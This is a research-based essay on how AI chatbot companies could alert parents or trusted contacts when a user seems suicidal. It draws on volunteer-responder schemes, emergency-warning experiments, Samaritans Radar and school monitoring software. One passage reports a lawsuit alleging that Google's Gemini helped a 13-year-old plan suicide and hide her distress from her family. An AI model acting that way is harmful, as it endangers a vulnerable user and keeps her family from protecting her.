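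AI systems may now be able to give such instructions more reliably than people do. Researchers built an AI coach called ChatCPR and compared its instructions with those dispatchers gave in 12 real emergency calls. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports that ChatCPR covered 100% of the basic steps in the guidelines and 99% of the advanced ones, while dispatchers covered 85% and 63%. General-purpose chatbots averaged 90% and 70% in simulated emergencies.

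The comparison scored the instructions, not the chest compressions, so a caller might still follow a calm dispatcher better than a complete checklist. ChatCPR also wasn't tested with a screaming relative or a bad line. Still, the dispatchers scored 63%, so professionals also leave out instructions under pressure.

A company could offer similar coaching to the father who receives an alert. He could type what his daughter has told him and get a suggestion for what to ask next. But he can't put the coach on speaker while he asks her whether she wants to die, so the help would have to come before they talk or during a pause. Coaching him would also be harder than coaching chest compressions, which follow the same rhythm for every adult, because a good reply to a teenager depends on what she has just said.

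### Volunteers who carry naloxone

An opioid overdose resembles a suicidal crisis a little more closely than a cardiac arrest does, because it often involves drug use that people hide or feel ashamed of. Anyone can treat an overdose with naloxone nasal spray, which reverses the effects of opioids within minutes.

Schwartz, Ataiants and colleagues (2020), in *Layperson reversal of opioid overdose supported by smartphone alert*, tested an app called UnityPhilly for a year in Kensington, a Philadelphia neighbourhood with many overdose deaths. They recruited 112 volunteers, about half of whom used opioids themselves. Nearly all had seen an overdose, and most had been trained to use naloxone. Newcomers got 15 to 20 minutes of overdose training, and everyone practised sending and receiving alerts with the staff.

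When a volunteer found someone overdosing and pressed a button, the app started a call to the emergency services and alerted the four closest volunteers within 15 minutes' travel. If one of them didn't respond within two minutes, the app alerted another volunteer. This resembles the sequence of contacts suggested earlier for families, and it shows that the technology is simple.

| What happened | Number |
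|---|---|
| Overdose alerts that volunteers raised | 291 |
| False alarms, mostly cancelled within two minutes | 89 |
| True alerts | 202 |
| True alerts in which a volunteer gave naloxone | 74 |
| First dose given by the volunteer who raised the alert | 52 |
| First dose given by a volunteer whom the app summoned | 22 |
| Patients reported to have recovered from the overdose | 71 of 74 |

In 44 of the 74 cases, volunteers reported acting at least five minutes before the ambulance arrived, which is a long time for someone who isn't breathing properly.

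The app may not be responsible for all 71 recoveries. In 52 cases, the person who gave naloxone was already there with it and might have given it without the app. The clearest benefit is in the 22 cases (11% of true alerts) where a summoned volunteer gave the first dose. Summoned volunteers also brought a second dose in four cases. There was no comparison group, and volunteers reported the outcomes themselves, so nobody knows how many of these patients would have died without the app.

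Of the 1,303 messages to nearby volunteers, 61% got no answer and 22% got a refusal. Some recipients had little reason to answer because the sender had already cancelled the alert. Those who rarely responded mostly said they were too far away or thought someone else would get there sooner, an example of diffusion of responsibility. A few people accepted many of the alerts. Only 34 of the 78 volunteers who received an alert ever accepted one, and one of them accepted 29. In *Predictive Dispatch of Volunteer First Responders*, researchers later used these records to predict which volunteers were worth alerting.

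The designers originally planned to have a computer-generated voice report the overdose to the emergency services. Philadelphia's ambulance service asked them to remove it because dispatchers wanted to question a person about what was happening. A parent who receives an email alert from an AI company similarly has nobody to question.

A company could easily copy the practice alerts, which would confirm that messages arrive and show each new contact what a real alert looks like. The follow-up survey suggested earlier for parents also looks feasible. Schwartz and colleagues sent volunteers a survey within 72 hours of each incident and got valid answers to 84% of these surveys, although they paid $5 for each.

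### How callouts affect the volunteers

Most volunteers seem to cope well. *Advancements in Public First Responder Programs for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review, cites a Danish survey in which 22 of 1,621 responders (1.4%) reported a severe psychological impact, and more than 99% were willing to continue. People who were badly shaken may have been less likely to answer the survey, so the true rate of severe impact could be higher.

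In *Psychological impact on first responders dispatched to out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Ganter, Ruf and colleagues found that resuscitations, dead patients and uncertainty about their own actions were especially stressful for volunteers. Those who practised CPR regularly seemed to suffer less. In *Smartphone activated community first responders' experiences of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests alerts*, Södersved Källestedt, Lindén and Bjurling-Sjöberg (2022) interviewed 14 Swedish volunteers, who described fear and ethical dilemmas that CPR practice alone had not prepared them for.

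Volunteers who offer emotional support more closely resemble the people who receive AI alerts. *The psychological burden of volunteers in psychosocial emergency care* draws on interviews with 36 people who had volunteered to comfort others straight after traumatic events. They described emotional and physical reactions to the work, relied heavily on support from people around them, and said they now valued their own lives and families more.

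All these volunteers chose to help strangers, and most could go home afterwards. A mother who finds her son after a suicide attempt is much closer to what happened, and may wonder for years whether she read the alert too late. Ganter and colleagues want alert systems to detect signs of stress in responders and offer support. A company could at least message the recipient a few days later to say where they can get help for themselves.

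### Watches that raise the alarm

Watches and phones can already detect some emergencies that nobody witnesses. After a hard fall, an Apple Watch calls the emergency services if the wearer stays still for about a minute and doesn't cancel the call. It then texts the wearer's emergency contacts with the location. Apple's phones and watches do much the same after a severe car crash.

Detecting a stopped heart is newer. *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* describes Google's Pixel Watch 3 as the first commercial smartwatch to use machine learning for this outside hospital. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* (van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues, 2026) is a case report of a watch detecting the spontaneous cardiac arrest of a patient at the end of life. A single case can show that detection is possible, but not how often a watch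 would miss an arrest or raise a false alarm.

*Investigating Users' Attitudes Toward Automated Smartwatch Cardiac Arrest Detection* explains that automatic detection is appealing because many people collapse with nobody there to call for help. The same argument supports alerts from chatbots, since a teenager may write about suicide at night when nobody else is awake. The UnityPhilly team has also explored detecting overdoses automatically, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Neighbor saving neighbor during an opioid crisis using a smartphone*.

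Apple's devices call emergency services before they notify relatives, so less depends on whether a relative sees the message. ChatGPT's alerts go to a parent or friend, and usually nobody else is on the way. Research on these watches has mostly studied detection, so there is little evidence from it about what emergency contacts do when the message arrives.

### Applying this to a suicidal crisis

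Like the volunteer schemes, Trusted Contact relies on people who have agreed to the role in advance. The schemes also give volunteers a specific task, directions and often a live coach, while an ambulance is already on its way. Companies could provide the task, directions and coaching fairly cheaply. Arranging professional backup would cost more, but it would matter most to a recipient who does everything right and still can't persuade the person to accept help.

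Volunteers in the Copenhagen trial had only a few minutes to help before professionals arrived, whereas no ambulance is on its way when an AI system sends an alert. A father may be the only person who knows that his daughter is in danger, and without him nothing might happen for weeks, so alerting him could plausibly do more good than alerting a CPR volunteer. But the trial is also a reason not to judge alerts by how many recipients act, because the volunteers did act and survival did not increase.

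The hardest difference to overcome is that a patient in cardiac arrest is unconscious, so the volunteer doesn't need the patient's trust or cooperation. The volunteer's job also ends when paramedics take over. A suicidal daughter can say she was joking or refuse to open the door, and she may feel better by morning but be in danger again a month later. Her father has to respond in a way that makes her willing to talk to him the next time.

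## Experiments on the wording, timing and number of alerts

Before the father can help his daughter, he has to understand the alert. Most experiments on this are about public warnings of tsunamis, chemical leaks and other physical hazards. People who receive those warnings have to protect themselves, whereas the father has to protect his daughter, so the results apply only partly to him.

### What the recipient has to work out

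*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on disaster research to describe how people get from a warning to an action. They must first receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand the words, and then they work through a series of questions.

| Question in the model | What the father has to decide |
|---|---|
| Is the threat real? | Whether the alert is genuine, and whether his daughter meant what she wrote |
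| Do I need to act? | How likely it is that she will hurt herself |
| What could I do? | Whether he can talk to her, phone a helpline or take her to hospital |
| What is the best option? | Which of these to do first |
| Do I need to do it now? | Whether it can wait until morning |

People who can't answer one of these questions usually look for more information if they think they have time. Researchers call this *milling*. The father might reread the email, check that it isn't a scam, and phone his wife to ask if she has noticed anything. Lindell and Perry warn that an ambiguous message can keep people milling until it is too late to act. They also argue that panic is rare, and that people respond badly to disasters more often because they lack information than because they reason poorly.

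People's response to a false alarm in Hawaii in January 2018 fits this account. Residents got a text message about an incoming ballistic missile, and officials took 38 minutes to announce that it was a mistake. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, people looked for information that could confirm the threat and help them decide what to do, rather than panicking.

Some milling would be useful in the father's case. Asking his daughter whether she is thinking about suicide is both the most direct way to find out and the first thing he should do to help. A good alert would therefore tell him to confirm the warning with her rather than search online.

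### Short messages and longer ones

American phone alerts could once hold only 90 characters. In *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014) tested whether longer messages would work better. They asked 155 adults to imagine getting one of four messages about a radiation hazard, so only about 40 people read each one. The table shows the share of readers who scored roughly in the top half of all participants.

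| Message | Understood and believed it | Saw the risk as personal | Would look for more information before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Reworded, 90 characters | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

The longest message did much better, but participants in a study probably read more carefully than people glancing at their phones. Emergency managers in a focus group preferred 140 characters because they thought the public wouldn't read more. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018) also found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation. The same six researchers wrote both works, so the second may not be independent evidence.

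A message may not need to be nearly that long. *Study shows longer emergency text alerts improve safety*, from START, an American research consortium on terrorism, reports that 280-character messages worked better than 90-character ones because they had room to state the hazard, the time until it struck and what to do.

Bean and colleagues also tested which parts of a long message mattered most, in an online experiment with 468 people that left out one part at a time. Without instructions, the share who scored high on understanding how to protect themselves fell from 52% to 17%, and the share strongly inclined to look for more information rose from 46% to 66%. Without a description of the hazard, the share who understood the risk fell from 55% to 33%, and the share who saw it as personal fell from 50% to 33%. Leaving out the sender, the location or the time did no clear harm.

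Current chatbot alerts identify the danger, but most of the instructions are behind a link. This experiment suggests that adding instructions to the message itself would be the most useful change.

Later experiments confirm that fuller messages are easier to understand, but not that they reduce milling (seeking confirmation before acting). In *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages* (2018), Sutton, Vos and colleagues randomly gave 401 adults, nearly all in California, different versions of a tsunami warning. Readers of a fuller version rated their understanding at 4.95 out of 6, compared with 4.27 for a 140-character version. They also found it easier to decide what to do (5.06 versus 4.41). But the two groups were about equally willing to act before confirming the warning elsewhere. A series of 11 short messages worked about as well as one long message, so a company could send an urgent first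 text and follow it with details.

Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, compared messages built from a standard template with two kinds that officials already use. The template covers the sender, the hazard, the place, the time and what to do. People who read the template messages understood and believed them more, and felt more able to act. Sutton (2025), in *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*, adds that all 973 participants were from New York City, and that the type of message made no difference to how easily they could decide or how much they wanted to look for more information. The template also did better in a repeat of the experiment with 1,676 people in five other cities.

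All these experiments measured what people said they would do in an imagined emergency. Together they provide good evidence that fuller alerts would help recipients understand the danger, but weaker evidence that such alerts would make them act sooner.

Which parts of a message matter most may also depend on the danger. *Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving out the same information had different effects in warnings about wildfires and chemical releases. The most important parts could be different again in alerts about suicide.

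Officials who write public alerts often leave out essential information. Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) found in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* that only 8.5% of the phone alerts they studied contained all five recommended parts. Alerts about missing people are the closest public equivalent to a chatbot alert, because they ask readers to help someone else. According to Sutton's slides, 98% of these alerts lacked crucial information, such as who was missing or what to do if readers found them.

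### Sender, time and links

Recipients can misread a message that seems clear to its writer. In one of Bean and colleagues' focus groups, some people took "Denver PD Shelter now" to mean that the Denver police were running a shelter. Others suspected that a police warning about radiation meant someone had hacked the system, or worried that a link might carry a virus.

An unexpected email about a suicidal child, with a link, could easily look like a scam. Practice alerts, like those in the Philadelphia overdose scheme, could reduce this problem. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) notes that people act more promptly when they already know how a warning might reach them.

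A familiar sender may also help. In an online experiment by Bean and colleagues, 63% of readers scored high on understanding and belief when a message named California's emergency agency, compared with 38% when it named the alert system. But fewer than 100 people read these two versions, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

The same researchers surveyed people who had received phone alerts during a severe flood in Boulder, Colorado, in 2013. This evidence is rarer and more valuable because it concerns what people did in a real emergency, although they had to remember it afterwards. Those who had received more information about when the flood would arrive started avoiding flood areas sooner. People in the focus groups also wanted to know when a message had been sent. Similarly, a father who receives an email about a "recent" conversation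 can't tell from that word when it took place.

The effect of links is less clear. People in Boulder who had received a message with a link started avoiding flood areas after 112 minutes on average, compared with 298 minutes for those who had not. However, the two groups had received different messages, so the link may not explain the difference. People who followed a link spent an average of 48 minutes on the page, though a few very long visits probably raise that figure. An alert about suicide risk should include the first instructions, so that a father can speak to his daughter without reading a linked page first.

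Alarming language seems unnecessary. In Boulder, people who felt more frightened by the alert did not act any sooner.

### False alarms and stated probabilities

Even a clear message may fail if earlier alerts were wrong. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, a siren has gone off by mistake several times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the mayor driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else had come. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, a response known as milling.

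LeClerc and Joslyn tested this effect in a laboratory in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants read a series of overnight temperature forecasts, with advice from a decision aid, and decided each time whether to pay to salt a town's roads. Not salting saved money but risked a large penalty if the roads froze. Some groups got more false alarms than others.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment with 354 participants. Those who had seen more false alarms followed the advice less often, and the effect was moderate. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more, leading them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

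Simple arithmetic shows why including a probability might help. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving it untreated on an icy night costs $6,000. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six (1,000 ÷ 6,000). If the chance is 20%, a good adviser will recommend salt, even though the road would stay clear on four nights out of five. People who see only the advice may think the adviser is usually wrong, but they can understand that the advice was sensible if they also see the 20% figure.

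The same reasoning applies to the father. If he would rather have 100 awkward conversations than miss one real crisis, he should go upstairs whenever the chance of a crisis is above 1%. But LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, points out that people often risk a larger loss to avoid a small certain one. The father may likewise be tempted to wait, risking a crisis to avoid a certain awkward conversation. An alert that gives a probability should therefore also give a firm instruction.

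A company would need to measure that probability before stating it, for example by asking recipients afterwards whether the concern was justified. It should not use the software's own confidence score unless it has checked it against what happened.

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguishes *compliance*, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which means relaxing when it doesn't. In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley gave people doing another task an imperfect automatic monitor to help them. A monitor that often missed problems mainly made people rely on it less. One that often raised false alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, although one might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance.

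Parents will usually discover a false alarm by asking their child, but they may never learn of a missed case. They could therefore keep assuming their child is safe because they have had no alerts, which is little evidence of safety. When parents link accounts, and again in each alert, the company could tell them that not getting an alert doesn't mean their child is safe.

### Repeated warnings and follow-up messages

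People also pay less attention to warnings because they have seen them before, even if every warning was correct, an effect called *habituation*. In a 2018 study, Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure how people responded to computer security warnings over five days. Attention fell with repetition, though it partly recovered overnight. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. In a three-week experiment on people's own phones, users also heeded warnings for longer if the warnings' appearance kept changing.

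People heed some familiar warnings more often than others. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users dismissed about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. The design of a warning and the danger it describes probably both affect whether people heed it.

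Most parents would probably get alerts too rarely to become used to them. The MMGuardian survey is mildly reassuring about those who get many, since most of the parents surveyed still opened alerts quickly, though it would have missed any who had stopped reading them. Parents are more likely to overlook an alert because it looks like the dozens of other notifications on their phone. A distinctive sound used only for urgent alerts could help.

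A second message, sent after the emergency, can also be useful. In an experiment described in Sutton's slides, people who read a complete follow-up, saying that the danger was over and what they could now do, felt more able to make decisions and felt less need to search for information. Follow-ups also improved their opinion of the organisation.

An AI company can't safely send an all-clear, because it doesn't know whether the daughter is out of danger. If it discovers that a reviewer made a mistake, it should correct the alert quickly. Otherwise, it could message the father the next day to ask whether he reached her and tell him how to arrange care.

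### Do people trust an alert from an AI system?

A father might take an alert less seriously because it came from software, or more seriously because he assumes the software detected something he missed. The closest experiments are on AI-written health information and AI search, where readers have less at stake and more time than someone responding to an alert.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied both the actual author of health information and the author named on its label. Participants trusted text written by AI more than text written by humans, but they trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI. If this applies to alerts, a company might do well to let AI help with the wording and to mention that a person reviewed the conversation, but only if one did.

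*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large randomised experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested ways of presenting AI-generated answers. Links to sources increased trust, even when the links were wrong. Showing the system's level of confidence reduced trust.

The second result seems to conflict with LeClerc and Joslyn's finding that probabilities helped. The results may differ because the people salting roads made many decisions and saw the outcomes, so they could learn that the probabilities were reliable. A father who receives his first alert has no such experience, so reading "we may be wrong" could give him an excuse to do nothing. The company should still admit its uncertainty, because he will soon discover that the alert was uncertain and may need to trust a second one.

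The result about links suggests that people's trust in an alert is a poor measure of its quality. A quotation from the daughter's conversation would probably make the alert more convincing, but it could be just as convincing if the quoted line came from a short story she was writing. A better test is whether recipients respond well to both true and false alerts.

### A vague alert and a fuller one

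The following case is invented. At 9:10 on a Tuesday evening, a 15-year-old called Maya tells a chatbot that she wants to die and may not be here in the morning. A reviewer at the company, Larkspur, reads the conversation, and at 9:45 the company alerts her father. A vague alert might read:

> We recently detected activity on Maya's account that may relate to self-harm. Please consider checking in with her. Visit our support page for resources.

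A fuller alert might read:

> This is the Larkspur safety team, writing at 9:45 pm on Tuesday. Maya may be thinking about suicide. At about 9:10 pm she wrote something that made us worry about her safety tonight. A trained staff member has read it, but we may have misunderstood her. Please go to her now, even if she seems fine. You could say, "I love you and I'm worried about you. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Asking will not put the idea in her head. If she says yes or won't answer, stay with her, keep medicines and guns locked away, and call 988 for advice. If she is hurt or about to hurt herself, call 911. If you are not with her, phone her. If you haven't reached her by 10:00 pm, ask someone nearby to go to her, and call 988. We have alerted only you. Reply YES when you are with her.

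Each change has some support, but the support varies a lot in strength.

| Change | Reason for it | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Names suicide | Bean and colleagues found that people understood the risk less without a description of the hazard | Moderate, from a different hazard |
| Puts instructions in the message | In the same experiment, leaving them out caused the largest drop in understanding | Moderate, from a different hazard |
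| Offers a first sentence to say | Gatekeeper courses teach people to ask directly, and practice helps a little | Indirect |
| Gives the time of the conversation and a time to act by | People in Boulder acted sooner when they knew more about the timing, but leaving out the time did no clear harm in an experiment | Weak |
| Explains what to do if she doesn't answer | Lindell and Perry argue that unanswered questions prolong milling | Reasoning from the model |
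| Admits uncertainty | Probabilities helped in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, but displays of confidence reduced trust in AI search | Mixed |
| Mentions a human reviewer | People trusted health information more when its label named a human source | Indirect |
| Tells him that nobody else has been alerted | Bystanders help less when they think others will | Indirect |

Bean and colleagues found that very short messages worked slightly better with the instruction before the hazard, but in long messages, getting instructions before learning what had happened confused readers. The fuller alert therefore states the danger first.

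Nobody has tested this alert, and none of the experiments described here used a message to a parent or friend about suicide. It could fail in ways that the research on hazards wouldn't predict. A frightened father might stop reading after the second sentence, or recite the suggested question so stiffly that Maya refuses to answer. The 10:00 pm limit is a guess, and some fathers might treat it as permission to wait until then.

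Researchers could begin by giving consenting parents one of the two alerts in a simulated evening and recording what each parent does first. They could then ask each parent to talk to an actor playing Maya. For half the parents, the alert should turn out to be wrong, so that researchers can see how they handle the mistake and whether they act on the next alert.

### What the fuller alert reveals

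Companies keep alerts short partly to protect the privacy of the person at risk. But the fuller alert tells Maya's father only three more things about her: that the concern is suicide, that she wrote the message at about 9:10, and that she may be in danger tonight. Most of the extra text is advice to him or information about the company.

So a company can add instructions, phone numbers and an admission of uncertainty with little loss of privacy. Including the three facts about Maya needs more justification. Naming suicide and conveying urgency seem worthwhile when a reviewer sees signs of immediate danger, because they affect what her father should do. If the reviewer sees only a passing dark thought, a milder alert would be more accurate and more private.

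Her father doesn't need to know her exact words or her reasons to sit with her and ask how she is. She may have written about a relationship he doesn't know about, or about him. If the conversation contains a detail that could protect her, such as what she plans to use, the company can often turn it into an instruction, like the one about locking away medicines, without quoting her.

The wrong person could also see the alert. Maya's brother, for example, might be holding their father's phone when the text arrives. The company could show only "Urgent: please open this now" on the locked screen and reveal the rest after the father unlocks it. That would keep her brother from reading the full message, but it would also make the notification look more like a scam, which is another reason to show parents a sample in advance.

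An adult who nominates a trusted contact could choose in advance how much information an alert should include. A company could offer the same choice to a teenager and parent when they link their accounts, and show them both the exact wording. They would then agree to the message at a time when neither was frightened.

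## Harms to the person the alert is about

An alert to a father about his daughter could make her life worse, even if it is clear and reaches him quickly. He might be violent, or the alert might reveal something she has good reason to hide. She might also stop telling anyone, including the chatbot, how she feels. The British charity Samaritans, which runs a suicide helpline, faced similar objections in 2014 when it launched an early alert system of this kind.

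### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans Radar was a free app for Twitter users. It scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases that might indicate distress, such as "I hate myself". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support, without human review. Researchers had used machine learning to help compile the list of phrases, according to Cardiff University's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving mobile app* (2014).

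Samaritans did not ask the people who wrote the tweets for consent or tell them that a follower had signed up. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* says the charity seemed to assume followers were friends. But a stalker could also follow someone and sign up, and the app would then have emailed the stalker whenever that person seemed most vulnerable.

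Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016) reports the charity's reply that subscribers could already see these tweets. They could, but a tweet sent to a few followers at three in the morning usually goes unread. Some people with mental health problems had relied on this to speak more freely, and they said the app would make them censor themselves. When the app launched, a director at Samaritans had argued that ignoring such posts risked driving the discussion underground, but critics expected the app itself to have that effect.

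At first, only organisations could ask Samaritans to exclude their tweets from Radar. The charity later let individuals opt out too, but they had to know about the app and write in. It suspended Radar after nine days, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015. According to *ICO* (2015), a post on the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs, the UK's data protection regulator concluded that the app had broken the law.

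Samaritans Radar ran for only nine days, which was too short to show how often stalkers would have used it or how many lives it might have saved. Most of the objections were predictions, although Samaritans did apologise for the stress the app had caused. Some people wanted the alerts. HuffPost UK's *Why the Samaritans Were the Worst Possible People to Run Samaritans Radar* mentions Ant Meads, a man with depression who sometimes used Twitter to call for help and would have liked the app to tell his friends. The article argues that the reaction would have been very different if people like him had controlled the app. OpenAI's Trusted Contact gives adults much of that control, since the person at risk chooses who receives the alert.

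### What school monitoring software finds

American schools have used such alerts on a much larger scale. Programs such as Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon scan what students write and search for on school devices or accounts, and alert staff to possible danger. The alerts often go to counsellors, who should be better prepared than most parents, but the counsellors may then tell the parents.

*Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation for The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, examined the use of Gaggle in Vancouver, Washington. In the year to October 2024, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students, roughly 10% of the district's students. At one arts school, the share was about one in four.

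These figures don't show that the software flagged too many students. According to K-12 Dive, a news site about schools, a federal survey found that nearly a third of teenage girls had seriously considered suicide. But Gaggle also looks for bullying and violence, and many of its alerts were false alarms. One student had written an essay about the importance of consent. Another, Bryn Foster, had to see the principal because of a mildly violent scene in a short story. Gaggle's staff review what the software flags before they alert a school, but they did not prevent these mistakes.

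Many competitors may have no human review. A study of 14 companies, described in UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*, found that 71% used AI to flag students but only 43% had human review teams. The researchers relied on the companies' websites, so some companies may review alerts without advertising it.

In 2023, the research organisation RAND published a study of these programs, based on existing evidence and interviews with dozens of school staff, parents and others. Staff and health care providers described cases in which the software had found students at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would probably have missed. But RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. In an essay for TIME, its researchers noted that no study had followed flagged students to see whether they were at risk,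 or counted the students at risk whom the software missed.

A later study, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, seems to provide stronger evidence of a benefit. It compared 65 American counties that had used Beacon continuously with 1,236 others. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties.

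That is probably too good to be true, because Beacon would have had to prevent about a quarter of all youth suicides in those counties, including those of young people who had left school or never typed anything worrying on a school computer. Counties that bought the software and kept using it may also have hired more counsellors. GoGuardian (2025) uses "we" when describing the analysis, which suggests the company carried it out or took part. The study includes a caution that it can't firmly establish cause and effect.

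The companies' own counts are even less believable. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, or around 1,000 a year, according to EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the software. Gaggle monitors about six million students, and at typical American rates one would expect at most a few hundred suicides a year among them. The claim could be true only if, without the software, these students would have been several times more likely than others to die by suicide.

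### Discipline, police and outing

An alert meant to get a student help can instead get them punished. A teacher told RAND's researchers that, after an alert, a school suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of sending them to a counsellor. The researchers heard other stories of schools using alerts for discipline, but these interviews can't show how often it happens.

Alerts can also bring the police to a student's home. RAND researchers found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to local police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff are available to read them. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones the school, and if nobody answers, it in rare cases asks the police to check on the student. An officer may be the only person who can reach the student, but armed police can frighten or hurt someone in a mental health crisis. No one has systematically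 recorded how these visits end, so it is unclear whether they help more students than they harm.

Other alerts have revealed students' sexual orientation or gender identity. The district in Vancouver accidentally gave Bryan and Lurye access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, including screenshots that Gaggle had stored behind links without passwords. They found that alerts had potentially outed at least six students to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Most staff in Durham had found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

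A chatbot company can protect some of a user's privacy by leaving the conversation out of the alert, as OpenAI does. But a father who receives the alert may still ask his daughter what is wrong, and she may feel she has to tell him that she is gay. If the company suggests questions for parents, it could advise them to ask about their child's safety and let the child choose whether to explain what is wrong.

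Schools also monitor some students more than others. According to Education Week (2021), a report on the software warned that students who can't afford their own computers are more exposed because they use a school computer for everything. Families who opt out often have to supply their own computer.

### The defenders' case

Supporters of the software argue that it finds children adults would otherwise overlook. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling, and that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of the cases the counsellor handles. Another counsellor said that even a false alarm can be a chance to get to know a student. The district pays about $328,000 for three years of the software, or roughly $5 per student a year. One extra counsellor would cost about the same but couldn't read what 22,000 students write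 at night.

A recent lawsuit describes the kind of case that supporters of alerts have in mind. The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google in November 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress from her family. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the complaint says the school's monitoring software flagged a document called "Funeral" and alerted staff, who intervened. Her father reached her while she was writing a suicide note. The complaint also says Google's products sent no alert. No court has ruled on these claims, but if they are accurate, the monitoring software's alert may well have saved her life.

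Some students use Gaggle's software to ask for help. A former superintendent near Seattle said that a student who may have been trafficked wrote messages knowing that Gaggle would pass them to a staff member.

These cases show that monitoring can help particular children. To judge whether it does more good than harm overall, researchers would need to follow students like the one who was suspended and the one outed in Durham, as well as those the alerts rescued. RAND recommended that schools track what happens to students after each alert, which would be a good start.

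### When the recipient is part of the danger

OpenAI sends each alert to one person, so a lot depends on whether that person is safe for the user to be around. If that person is a violent father, an alert with instructions to go to his daughter immediately and stay with her could put her in more danger than her suicidal thoughts do, and better wording would not solve this.

People also turn to chatbots because of trouble with the people who might receive an alert. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis. About 40% said a distressing event in a relationship had led them to use it. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with. Another was distressed about being LGBTQ+ but had not come out, and described their friends as judgemental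 and the area as homophobic.

A company can't always tell which recipients are dangerous. An abusive husband could pressure his wife into making him her trusted contact, then treat any alert as proof that she has been complaining about him. Reviewers can look for signs of abuse in the conversation, but she may avoid mentioning it because he reads her phone.

Reviewers can also be wrong to cancel an alert. A teenager who doesn't want her parents to know she is at risk could falsely claim that her father hits her. If reviewers always cancel the alert after such a claim, other teenagers will learn to make the same claim, but if they always send the alert, they will sometimes inform an abuser. Reviewers should neither ignore her claim nor leave her without help, so they need someone else to alert.

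### Whether the prospect of an alert keeps people silent

Alerts may also harm people who are never the subject of one. People who expect a chatbot to tell their family may stop confiding in it, which would leave no record of their danger.

The best experimental evidence on confidentiality comes from medicine. In a trial published in 1997, Carol Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 students at three Californian high schools. Some students, chosen at random, heard the doctor promise confidentiality. Of these students, 47% were willing to disclose sensitive information and 67% were willing to seek care in future, compared with 39% and 53% of those who heard no promise.

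Ford and colleagues also found that 72% of students said they would return to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, compared with 62% when the doctor explained that there were exceptions. A chatbot that warns users about alerts is more like the second doctor. The experiment suggests that an honest warning would put some teenagers off, though most would still talk. But the students were answering questions about an imagined appointment, and few were likely to have been in crisis.

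Research on suicide suggests that the effect could be larger. In 2003, Lothen-Kline and colleagues reported that far fewer teenagers in a prevention study disclosed suicidal thoughts when the researchers had told them that such answers would not stay confidential. The researchers compared successive groups rather than assigning teenagers at random, so other differences may have contributed. The finding also may not apply to AI alerts, because a teenager who is desperate to talk may accept the risk of an alert, whereas one filling in a questionnaire loses little by lying.

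Students also change their behaviour when schools monitor them. The Vancouver counsellor said they find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. In Oklahoma, a teenager called Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to a chatbot without alerts may also get worse answers about suicide.

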